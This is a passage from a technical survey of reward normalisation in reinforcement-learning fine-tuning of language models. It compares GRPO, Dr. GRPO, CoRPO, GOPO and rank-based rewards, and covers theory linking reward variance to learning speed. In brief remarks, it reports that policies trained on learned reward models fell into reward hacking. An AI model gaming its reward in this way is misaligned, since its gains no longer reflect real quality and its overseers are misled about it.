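Even with perfect rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that this division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, because the rewards for those questions vary least. They call this a question-level difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

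Subtracting the mean introduces no such bias. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which a baseline in principle shouldn't depend on, but *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this only shrinks all advantages by the same factor. For instance, answer A has a quality of 9 and the other three average 5.33, a difference of 3.67. A's deviation from the full group mean is 2.75, which is three quarters of that difference.

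Bay and Yearick also calculate exactly what the division does when rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If *k* of *m* responses are right, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(m-k)}}{m}.$$

Let $\Delta s$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the right responses minus its average over the wrong ones. The update for the prompt is $\sigma\,\Delta s$ under GRPO and $\sigma^2\,\Delta s$ under Dr. GRPO. With eight responses, $\sigma$ is 0.50 when four are right and 0.33 when one is right. For the same $\Delta s$, the update from the group with one right response is 66% as large as the update from the evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. Evenly split groups therefore have the most influence under both methods, and GRPO gives extra weight to very hard or easy questions only relative to Dr. GRPO.

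With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average probability *p* of a right answer, while GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. This function has slope $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it is steepest near 0 and 1. Under GRPO, raising a question's success rate from 1% to 2% therefore counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that extremely easy or hard problems contribute 24.7% of the total gradient when advantages are divided by the standard deviation of rewards, compared with 13.9% when they are not.

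Some developers may want to divide by the standard deviation. In a simulation with 6,000 very simple prompts, GRPO made progress on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, stalled. Liu, Chen and colleagues' training runs don't settle whether the division is harmful, because Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length. That other change probably explains their main result, that wrong answers became much shorter. Li and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of the standard deviation better because they averaged over tokens in the same way in every run.

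With preference rewards, a small standard deviation may mean that the responses are similar in quality, or only that the reward model uses a narrow range of scores for that prompt. Not dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts with large reward gaps. This is right if one point of reward means the same on every prompt, as in Whitfill and Slocum's medical example. But if the reward model spreads its scores more widely on poems than on medical questions, poems will dominate training. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents this, so it is a reasonable safeguard when the scale across prompts is unreliable. Batch scaling does not prevent it, because it preserves the differences in scale between prompts.

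### The case for keeping the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer a more general defence in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, treating the division as a way of adjusting the step size. The safe step size depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. They prove that, for questions with one right answer, the curvature of the success probability $p$ is at most proportional to the reward variance, $p(1-p)$. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes steps larger where the curvature is low and smaller where it may be high.

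The paper then compares guarantees on how fast training converges with and without dividing by the standard deviation. The two differ by a factor of 2.5 times the average standard deviation, so the guarantee with division is better whenever that average is below 0.4. This condition is easy to meet, because the average can be at most 0.5, and only reaches that if the model gets every question right exactly half the time. However, these guarantees are worst-case bounds, not actual speeds. The proof also assumes exact gradients and no interference between questions, although the paper reports that interference grew during training.

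The experiments give the division moderate support. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, training accuracy after 300 steps was about 3 points higher with the division on easier questions and 7 points higher on harder ones. The gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a harder training set, group scaling did best on separate competition problems, followed by batch scaling and then no scaling, but this result comes from a single run. When the model could already solve most of the training set, the three methods ended with about the same results.

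Ge and colleagues' variant, IS-GRPO, keeps normalised steps without the difficulty bias. It selects questions with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards, then divides each question's advantages by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so each question has the same overall weight as under Dr. GRPO. IS-GRPO had a small lead on the largely solved training set.

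These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the studies used different rewards. When a checker marks answers right or wrong, a low standard deviation usually means that one outcome is rare, and that outcome is informative. But when a learned reward model scores similar responses, most of the variation behind a low standard deviation may be noise. Preference-based training resembles the second case, so Li and colleagues' results are more relevant to it, although they come from one language model and one reward model.

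### When the group mean is a poor baseline

Subtracting the mean can also reinforce a bad answer when the other answers to the same prompt are worse. Suppose four answers to a difficult prompt have qualities of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and anything below 6 is unacceptable. The mean is 1.5, so the first answer gets an advantage of 1.73 after normalisation, and training makes it more likely even though it is unacceptable.

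Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, found that this is common early in training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to programming problems, with graded rewards. In a batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each, 18% of the responses were failures with positive advantages. Their remedy, called CoRPO, sets a minimum for the baseline:

$$b=\max(R_{\text{min}},\ \text{mean reward}),$$

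where $R_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest reward for an acceptable response. With a minimum of 6, the four bad answers get advantages of −3, −5, −5 and −5 before any scaling. For the sky answers, the mean of 6.25 is already above the minimum, so nothing changes.

Garg and Venkatesh measured how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. On two tests that resembled the training task, CoRPO scored lower than GRPO on one (83.2% against 87.1%) and tied on the other. On four tests that differed from the training task, CoRPO did better on three and tied on the fourth. A simpler version that always used the minimum as the baseline beat GRPO on all four, and its largest gain was from 50% to 64%. These tests were small, and the two on coding had only 98 examples between them.

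A positive advantage for a failure may not be a mistake, because making an answer of quality 3 more likely at the expense of answers of quality 1 raises average quality. A fixed baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so always subtracting a fixed minimum should push the policy in the same average direction as subtracting the mean, although the individual updates differ. When every sampled answer is bad, a fixed minimum makes all of them less likely and shifts probability to answers that the policy did not sample. This encourages exploration, which may explain the better results on unfamiliar tasks. Garg and Venkatesh also credit exploration, and report that CoRPO's smaller updates slowed learning on the training task.

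The remedy is hard to apply to ordinary preference rewards. Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, so no single minimum works for all prompts. A developer could use the score of an acceptable anchor response as the minimum, but would need such a response for every prompt.

The group mean can also be a biased estimate of how hard a prompt is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) examines groups that contain both right and wrong answers, the only ones that produce a learning signal. If a model answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, the average success rate in such groups of eight answers is about 15%. This bias makes hard prompts look easier than they are and easy prompts look harder. The paper proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the error but does not remove it.

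### Dead zones for small differences

Another way to handle small differences is to ignore them. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, do this when training software agents, which are language models that edit code over many steps. Automated tests show whether an agent has fixed a bug, but all failed attempts get a reward of zero, even if some came close. The policy therefore compares pairs of its own failed attempts, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the researchers apply a dead zone to each standardised score $z_i$:

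$$u_i=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(|z_i|-0.5,\,0)}{0.5}\right).$$

Scores within half a standard deviation of the mean become zero, and the tanh function flattens large ones. The researchers then centre the remaining scores, divide by the largest absolute value and multiply by 0.15. The resulting scores are small enough that a failed attempt can never get a higher reward than a successful one.

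To show the effect, suppose the four sky answers are failed attempts. Standardised with the sample standard deviation, their scores are 0.77, 0.49, 0.21 and −1.46. B and C fall in the dead zone and get zero. A and D become 0.49 and −0.96, and after centring and rescaling their rewards are 0.15 and −0.15. The procedure ignores the small differences, but the final rewards no longer show that D is much further from the mean than A.

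On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 31.0% of tasks with test results alone and 32.0% with the additional rewards but no dead zone or tanh function. Adding the dead zone raised this to 32.6%, and then adding the tanh function to 33.2%. The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts went from 45.6% to 44.0% and then to 46.6%. The reported standard deviations for the main runs at this model size range from 0.5 to 1.4 points, so the benefit of the dead zone is uncertain.

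With random rewards in the same range, average accuracy barely changed, at 30.9%, but the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts fell from 45.0% to 42.8%. Random rewards may therefore reduce the variety of successful solutions, though this comes from a single comparison.

This dead zone does not prevent illusory advantages, because it is applied after the scores are divided by their standard deviation. Scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 become 1, 0 and −1, and the top and bottom attempts still get the full 0.15 and −0.15. If every attempt in the group failed and GRPO then normalises the rewards again, the factor of 0.15 cancels. To filter out noise, the threshold would have to apply to the gaps between the original scores and be close to the reward model's typical error. A single threshold for all prompts would also work only if the reward scale were roughly the same across them.

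## Reward variance and the speed of learning

When an algorithm does not rescale small reward gaps, they make learning slow. Reward variance measures how far apart the rewards are. It is the variance of the reward over the responses that the current policy would write to a prompt *x*:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's mean reward for that prompt. It also equals half the average squared gap between two responses sampled independently. If $r$ and $r'$ are their rewards, then

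$$\mathbb{E}[(r-r')^2]=\mathbb{E}[r^2]+\mathbb{E}[r'^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[r']=2\big(\mathbb{E}[r^2]-\bar r^2\big)=2\operatorname{Var}(r).$$

For a policy that writes the four sky answers equally often, the average squared gap in quality is 19.4, so the variance is 9.7.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward. The reference policy from the earlier example writes A, B, C and D with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, which gives a variance of 9.4. With the same rewards, the best policy at $\beta=2$ almost never writes D and has a variance of only 1.3.

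### Margins and gradient noise

Rewards can have high variance even when the gaps between them are wrong. If all four answers are equally likely, the rewards 100, 8, 7 and 1 have a variance of 1,688, mostly because of one exaggerated gap. With rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 1, swapping those of A and D leaves the variance at 9.7 but makes training favour the worst answer. Conversely, the rewards 0.009, 0.008, 0.007 and 0.001 are margin-aware but have a variance of about 0.00001. Multiplying all rewards by *c* multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so comparing reward models by variance requires putting them on a common scale first.

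Reward variance also differs from the variance of gradient estimates, which is the batch-to-batch noise in the update. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that subtracting a baseline reduces this noise. The subtraction does not change reward variance, because it shifts all rewards for a prompt equally.

The two are related, however, because wider reward gaps increase both the average update and its noise. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on reasoning with text and images, expresses the noise as reward variance multiplied by a factor that depends only on the policy. This formula is exact only if responses with unusual rewards don't also have unusually large or small gradients.

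### Why low variance slows learning

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the gradient of the expected reward *V* for a prompt. If rewards lie between −1 and 1,

$$\|\nabla V\|\le 6LJ\operatorname{Var}(r)^{1/3},$$

where *L* is the maximum response length in tokens and *J* limits how strongly the parameters affect the scores of individual tokens.

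The proof divides the responses by whether their reward is within *c* of the mean. Those within *c* contribute at most $2LJc$ to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the others have a total probability of at most $\operatorname{Var}(r)/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4LJ\operatorname{Var}(r)/c^2$. Setting $c=\operatorname{Var}(r)^{1/3}$ and adding the two contributions gives the bound. The bound holds however low the mean reward is, so a policy whose responses are all equally bad gets almost no gradient.

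A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ruled this out by showing that the variance *v*, averaged over prompts, cannot grow faster than

$$\frac{dv}{dt}\le k\,v^{4/3},\qquad k=24L^2J^2.$$

Integrating this inequality shows that if the variance starts at $v_0$, it cannot grow rapidly before time $3/(k\,v_0^{1/3})$. Until then, the parameters stay close to their initial values, so the average of any reward, including true quality, barely changes. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward therefore grows at least in proportion to $v_0^{-1/3}$. Cutting the initial variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

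The theorem applies to any language model that picks tokens with the usual softmax function, with or without a KL penalty. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It gives only a minimum training time, so high reward variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. The minimum is very loose because it contains a factor of $1/(8L^2)$, which is about one in two million for responses of $L = 512$ tokens. The theorem therefore supports a general trend but can't be used to forecast training time.

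### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward that orders every pair of responses correctly can raise true quality arbitrarily slowly, while one that orders almost every pair incorrectly raises it much faster. For this result, they assume exact gradients and a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable score for every response.

The slow reward in their proof orders all responses correctly but keeps their rewards within an interval of width 1/*T*. The variance is then at most $1/T^2$, and the time to reach a given improvement grows at least in proportion to *T*. The fast reward gives 1 to a single good response and ranks all the others in the wrong order, with rewards near 0. For the sky answers, it might give A a reward of 1, D 0.03, C 0.02 and B 0.01. This reward orders three of the six pairs correctly, but with *n* possible responses the share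 of correctly ordered pairs is at most 2/*n*, which is close to zero for a language model.

Learning is guaranteed to be fast only if the good response is likely to begin with, because the guaranteed time is inversely proportional to that response's initial probability. Any particular long answer has a tiny initial probability, so the guarantee has little practical value for a real language model.

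The proof of slow learning also applies to a reward that uses its full range but gives high values only to responses that the policy almost never writes. The responses that the policy does write then receive nearly equal rewards. The slow learning is therefore not just a result of the reward's small scale, which a larger step size would fix.

This is also why the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives 1 to response Y and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for an equally good response Z. A policy that often writes Y but almost never Z will learn quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes Z but almost never Y. This dependence doesn't apply to best-of-N selection, where the paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

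### Experiments with a known true reward

To test these results, Razin and colleagues treated the reward model ArmoRM as the true measure of quality. They trained five reward models on 80% of about 41,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. They used the remaining prompts to train the policy, a small open language model called Pythia-2.8B. The reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's responses instead of UltraFeedback. The researchers made a sixth reward model by multiplying the true rewards by 0.001 on half the prompts, which reduces the variance without changing how the responses to each prompt are ranked.

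The policy was trained with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation. Each prompt had two responses, so each advantage is the difference between the two rewards, and the average squared advantage is twice the reward variance.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
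|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, scaled down on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers first rescaled each reward to a total variance of 1 across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. A reward variance of 0.630 therefore means that 63% of the total variance comes from differences between responses to the same prompt, and the rest from differences between prompts. For the true reward, only about 26% comes from differences between responses to the same prompt.

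The scaled-down reward raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised true quality faster than training on the true reward. This lead was temporary because, with longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking. Policies trained on accurate rewards also reached a given true quality with a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy.

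The scaled-down reward is an unusual test case because it is margin-aware within every prompt. However, half the prompts barely influence training. The result is therefore good evidence that a common scale across prompts is valuable, but it does not show that training with ordinary accurate reward models is slow.

The evidence for a general link between reward variance and learning speed is mixed. The table gives correlations with the gain in true quality after one epoch, across the six reward models in each experiment. Accuracy here is measured on pairs from the policy and UltraFeedback combined.

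| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different fine-tuning data | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Variance alone was a strong predictor only in the first experiment, while variance and accuracy were strong predictors together in four of the five. Six reward models are a small sample. Variance correlated more strongly with the gain in the reward used for training, at 0.66 to 0.98, but part of this correlation is automatic, because choosing better responses raises the rescaled reward by more when more of the reward's variance is within prompts.

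In the last experiment, rescaling gave all six reward models the same average reward variance, so the theorem's average-variance term no longer distinguished them. Their variance before rescaling still correlated at 0.94 with the gain in the training reward. Something besides average variance must have affected the gain, perhaps how evenly the variance was spread across prompts.

### When errors in the reward help

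*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation of how an imperfect reward can outperform the true one. In a simple policy with an independent score for each response, training with exact gradients changes a response's score at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the policy's mean reward. The score of a common mediocre response can therefore rise faster than that of a rare excellent one.

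The reference policy for the sky answers has a mean quality of 5.6. The scores of A, B and C initially rise at rates of 0.34, 0.48 and 0.56, so C gains most although it is the worst of the three. If C's reward were 5 instead of 7, the rates would be 0.42, 0.64 and 0.08, and the rewards would still be in the right order. Training on the true reward gives the steepest improvement at each moment, but it is not always fastest over a whole run. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, and that giving it a low reward can prevent this.

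They also find that errors usually do little harm when they affect responses that the policy rarely writes, or when the mistaken reward is below the policy's initial average. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, ranking accuracy generally predicted RLHF results better when adjusted for the harm each mistake does, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. The theory covers a single prompt with exact gradients and a simplified policy, but it means that exact margins do not guarantee the fastest learning in a short run.

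### How much the policy matters in practice

Razin and colleagues tested the dependence on the policy with four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true quality, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the heading.

| Policy and algorithm | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, RLOO | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
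| Llama-3.2-1B, RLOO | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RLOO | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-1B, GRPO | 0.080 | 0.101 | 0.131 | 0.067 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 0.279 | 0.274 | 0.290 | 0.281 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.159 |

With RLOO, the best reward model was different for each policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it never produced the largest gain in true quality. It ordered only 64–68% of the policies' response pairs correctly, which means that much of what it rewarded was not real improvement.

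For three larger policies of about 3 billion parameters, however, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B ranked first with all three, though its lead was within the error range for one. It also had the highest RewardBench score. The best reward model can therefore depend on the policy, but a good general benchmark is still a reasonable starting point for choosing one.

Other researchers have also found that accuracy is a better guide to best-of-N selection than to training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its benchmark strongly predict best-of-N results, but that RLHF results also depend on whether the reward model and policy come from the same model family. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N selection, but two of them quickly led to reward hacking under PPO. Neither finding shows that low reward variance causes this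 difference.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO removes much of the effect. With large groups, its update for a prompt is roughly $\nabla V$ divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. The bound on the gradient then becomes

$$\frac{\|\nabla V\|}{\sigma}\le\frac{6LJ\sigma^{2/3}}{\sigma}=6LJ\sigma^{-1/3},$$

which grows as $\sigma$ shrinks, so low variance no longer forces the update to be small. The scaled-down reward that did so badly with RLOO should therefore work almost as well as the true reward with GRPO, which cancels the factor of 0.001.

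Razin and colleagues did not include that reward in their GRPO runs. They also appear to have used two responses per prompt, so the size of the gap between the two rewards had no effect. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain in true quality.

Low variance can still slow GRPO when good responses are rare. If the policy writes a much better response 0.1% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain one. In the other groups, normalisation mostly amplifies noise.

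In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to speed up GRPO by deliberately raising the reward variance. Their method adjusts the rewards to maximize their variance while keeping the same mean, staying within fixed limits and not reversing the order of any two responses. The adjusted rewards have at most three distinct values.

For example, if the four sky answers are equally likely and rewards can range from 0 to 10, the method changes rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 1 to 10, 10, 5 and 0. The variance rises from 9.7 to 17.2, but GRPO cancels this increase by dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages change from 0.88, 0.56, 0.24 and −1.69 to 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. A and B are now tied, which the method allows, and C's advantage becomes negative.

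The method nevertheless produced higher true rewards than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. Yang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with two reward models, using groups of eight and running each setting four times. They present the result as support for the link between variance and speed, but the improvement must come from the new spacing of the rewards, since the advantages have the same overall size in both methods. The new spacing may help because merging similar rewards removes unreliable distinctions.

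### Groups with no spread

As noted earlier, a group whose rewards are all equal provides no learning signal. If a task is marked right or wrong and the policy succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *m* responses ties with probability

$$p^m+(1-p)^m.$$

If a policy solves a task 50% of the time, the chance that eight independent attempts all succeed or all fail is 0.8%. This chance rises to 43% when the success rate is 90% or 10%, and to 92% when it is 99% or 1%. A group with identical rewards gives no learning signal if the training method only compares rewards within the group. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) therefore recommends training on tasks that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

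Such ties are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined 16,882 GRPO training steps on competition maths problems with groups of eight, and 58.8% had no reward variance. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Only the KL penalty affects the policy in these steps. *RubricRM* (2026), which trains a judge of generated images with GRPO, filters out "saturated" groups. Filtering can avoid wasted updates, but it does not help the policy find better responses.

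Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can help when low reward variance slows learning. Razin and colleagues (2023) found many prompts with almost no reward variance in three of seven text-generation datasets, even though the responses were far from optimal. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and encouraging more random responses were not enough. But for some datasets, fine-tuning on only 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

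Discriminative reward models rarely produce exact ties because their scores are continuous, but GRPO treats a near tie very differently from an exact one. *AWM* (2026), a paper on agents that read long documents, adds $10^{-6}$ to the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. If one of eight responses then scores 0.0001 above the other seven, which are tied, its advantage is 2.57. The advantage would be 2.65 for a gap of 1 and 0 for an exact tie.

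### Why scaling adds no information

The simplest way to increase reward variance is to multiply every reward by the same number. Multiplying by 10 increases the variance a hundredfold, but it also makes the reward model's errors ten times as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not change. A response that the reward model wrongly ranks first still ranks first.

Without a KL penalty, scaling the rewards has the same effect on a basic gradient step as scaling the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels this effect because it adjusts its steps to the typical size of the gradient. But Adam rescales the combined gradient of a batch, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute little to the update. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling the rewards did not change their results.

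They suggest that scaling might help if developers also sample more responses per prompt, which makes the gradient estimate more reliable. They also suggest training reward models to produce larger margins. This would help only if the larger margins reflect real differences in quality, and the margin losses described earlier do not ensure that.

Some of the variance in learned rewards is noise. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave different scores to the same response. Reducing the variance can therefore help. *ARIA* (2025), a paper on training language agents, gives similar actions a shared reward instead of relying on each action's single observed outcome. This lowered reward variance on all four tasks and made training more stable and efficient, probably because much of the variance it removed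 was noise.

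## Rewards built from rankings

If much of the variation in a reward model's scores is noise, a developer can discard the scores and keep only the order in which they rank the responses. Because reward models learn from comparisons, this order is usually more reliable than the size of the gaps between scores, which depends partly on how long the model was trained. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) conclude that policy updates should use the order alone. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) add that a single extreme score shifts the group mean and so distorts every other advantage in the group.

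With rewards of 100, 8, 7 and 1 for the sky answers, the good answer B got almost as negative an advantage as the bad answer D. Evenly spaced rewards, which can be built from the answers' ranks, made B's advantage positive.

However, the order of two responses is more reliable for some pairs than for others. In the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.1 means that a judge would pick the higher-scoring response about 52% of the time, while a gap of 5 means more than 99%. Converting scores to ranks makes the two gaps equal if the responses are neighbours in the order. If responses A to D have accurate rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 1, the advantages of B and C differ by only 0.32, so swapping them by mistake does little harm. With ranks, that difference grows to 0.89, while the difference between C and D shrinks from 1.93 to 0.89. Ranks thus increase the harm from confusing similar responses and reduce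 the harm from confusing very different ones. They should help most when a reward model's main fault is extreme scores, and least when it often misorders responses that are nearly equal.

### Replacing scores with ranks

Choi and colleagues' method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), changes only the advantage in GRPO. If $\rho(i)$ is the rank of response *i* in a group of *G*, with 1 for the best, then

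$$A_i=2-\big(\rho(i)-1\big)\frac{4}{G-1}.$$

The best response gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others lie at equal intervals in between. The four sky answers get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2.

The experiments compared GOPO with GRPO by training Qwen3 models of three sizes to summarise posts and to chat, with eight responses per prompt and publicly available reward models. GPT-5 compared responses from the two policies at matching points in training on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The response that won on most of these criteria won overall. The table gives GOPO's win rate, averaged over three sampling temperatures.

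| Policy size (parameters) | Task | All checkpoints | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Summaries | 55% | 56% |
| 1.7 billion | Chat | 51% | 52% |
| 4 billion | Summaries | 53% | 51% |
| 4 billion | Chat | 53% | 54% |
| 8 billion | Summaries | 57% | 56% |
| 8 billion | Chat | 53% | 57% |

GOPO is ahead in every row, though often only slightly. Its policies also had higher average reward-model scores, even though their training ignored the size of those scores. Choi and colleagues report that GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. On summaries, the 8-billion-parameter GOPO policy reached that reward at step 100 of 200, and its responses at that point won 52% of comparisons with those of the final GRPO policy. On chat, it needed 125 of the 200 steps.

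The comparison has a confound, because GOPO's advantages are larger overall. In GRPO, the squared advantages in a group always average 1. In GOPO, they are the squared deviations of *G* consecutive ranks from their mean, multiplied by the square of the spacing. The variance of *G* consecutive whole numbers is $(G^2-1)/12$, so the average is

$$\left(\frac{4}{G-1}\right)^2\frac{G^2-1}{12}=\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}.$$

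For groups of eight this is 1.71, so a typical GOPO advantage is about 1.31 times as large as a GRPO one. Both methods used the same learning rate. The problem would be clearest with groups of two, where GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1 and GOPO gives +2 and −2. The methods then use the same information and differ only in scale.

Choi and colleagues derive this ratio and use it to explain why GOPO's KL divergence from the starting policy grows faster. But they don't report a run with GOPO's advantages divided by 1.31 to match GRPO's, which would be a simple way to show how much of the speed-up comes from scale. Scale probably doesn't explain all of it. If progress were proportional to step size, steps 1.31 times as large would save about a quarter of the training, not half. The Adam optimiser would also cancel most of a constant factor, although they don't say which optimiser they used.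 But Adam rescales the reward and penalty gradients together, so larger advantages would still weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, as if the developer had lowered $\beta$.

Niu and colleagues avoid this problem by turning ranks into rewards instead of advantages. If $r_i$ is the rank of response *i* and $r_{\max}$ the lowest rank in the group, the reward is

$$\frac{r_{\max}-r_i}{r_{\max}-1},$$

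which runs from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst. GRPO's standard normalisation then gives the advantages the same overall size as it would with the original scores.

They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for writing, then trained it with each of two public reward models, using either the scores or their ranks. Everything else stayed the same, so this is the cleanest test of converting scores to ranks. A separate critic model graded the results on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks in six domains.

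| Reward model | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on scores | Trained on ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 70.90 | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM, 8 billion parameters | 70.90 | 73.12 | 74.71 |

The ranks did better in all six domains with both reward models. The differences are small in absolute terms, and Niu and colleagues give no error ranges, but using ranks increased the improvement from reinforcement learning by 38% with Skywork and 72% with URM.

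Changing the reward model made a much bigger difference. Niu and colleagues trained their own model to read four responses together and rank them, and the policy trained with it scored 81.33. This suggests that a more suitable reward model matters more than converting scores into ranks. The model has a drawback for larger groups, because it ranks eight responses as two separate sets of four. A mediocre response that comes first in a weak set can outrank a better one that comes second in a strong set, which would violate order preservation.

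The maths results are less informative about ranks. A correct answer earns 1 point, and the ranking adds up to 0.1 to break ties between equally correct answers. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 36.3% with GRPO to 38.0%, but ordering equally correct answers at random already gave 37.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on judging quality. A likely cause is a rule that stops correct answers from getting advantages below −0.001 and wrong answers from getting advantages above 0.001. When all eight answers in a group are correct, some can then get large positive advantages while none gets one below −0.001, so training reinforces correct answers where GRPO would learn nothing. In a separate comparison on eight maths benchmarks, the lead over GRPO disappeared when both methods sampled 16 responses per prompt. This fits the explanation, because larger groups are less likely to be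 all correct or all wrong.

### Evidence for keeping the scores

Ranks lost in a direct comparison by Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, a paper on teaching language models to write jokes. For each of 1,200 prompts, they collected 24 jokes and had a language model compare them in pairs, which gave every joke a rating. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate all 24 jokes, weighting each one by

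$$w_i=\frac{e^{A_i}}{\sum_j e^{A_j}}.$$

Ajayi and Mitra compared two ways of setting $A_i$. One used the joke's rating after group normalisation, and the other used its rank, with values at equal intervals from 1 for the best joke to −1 for the worst. On 50 news headlines, the model trained on ratings scored 1,093.50 and the one trained on ranks scored 955.15. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 69% of direct comparisons. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that ranks discard information about how much better some jokes are than others.

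However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of that information, because the ranks also had a smaller standard deviation than the ratings (0.602 compared with 1.0), which makes the weights more equal. With ranks, the worse half of the jokes still received 26% of the total weight. All the weights are positive, so the model imitates bad jokes less, but training never pushes it away from them. Dividing the rank-based values by 0.602 would have given both versions the same spread.

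Other results in the paper weaken the case against ranks. Both versions scored below the starting model, which scored 1,145.16. When Ajayi and Mitra repeated the comparison with models that write out their reasoning before the joke, the scores were almost equal, at 957.35 for ratings and 949.66 for ranks. Also, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, the method never trains the model on its own jokes.

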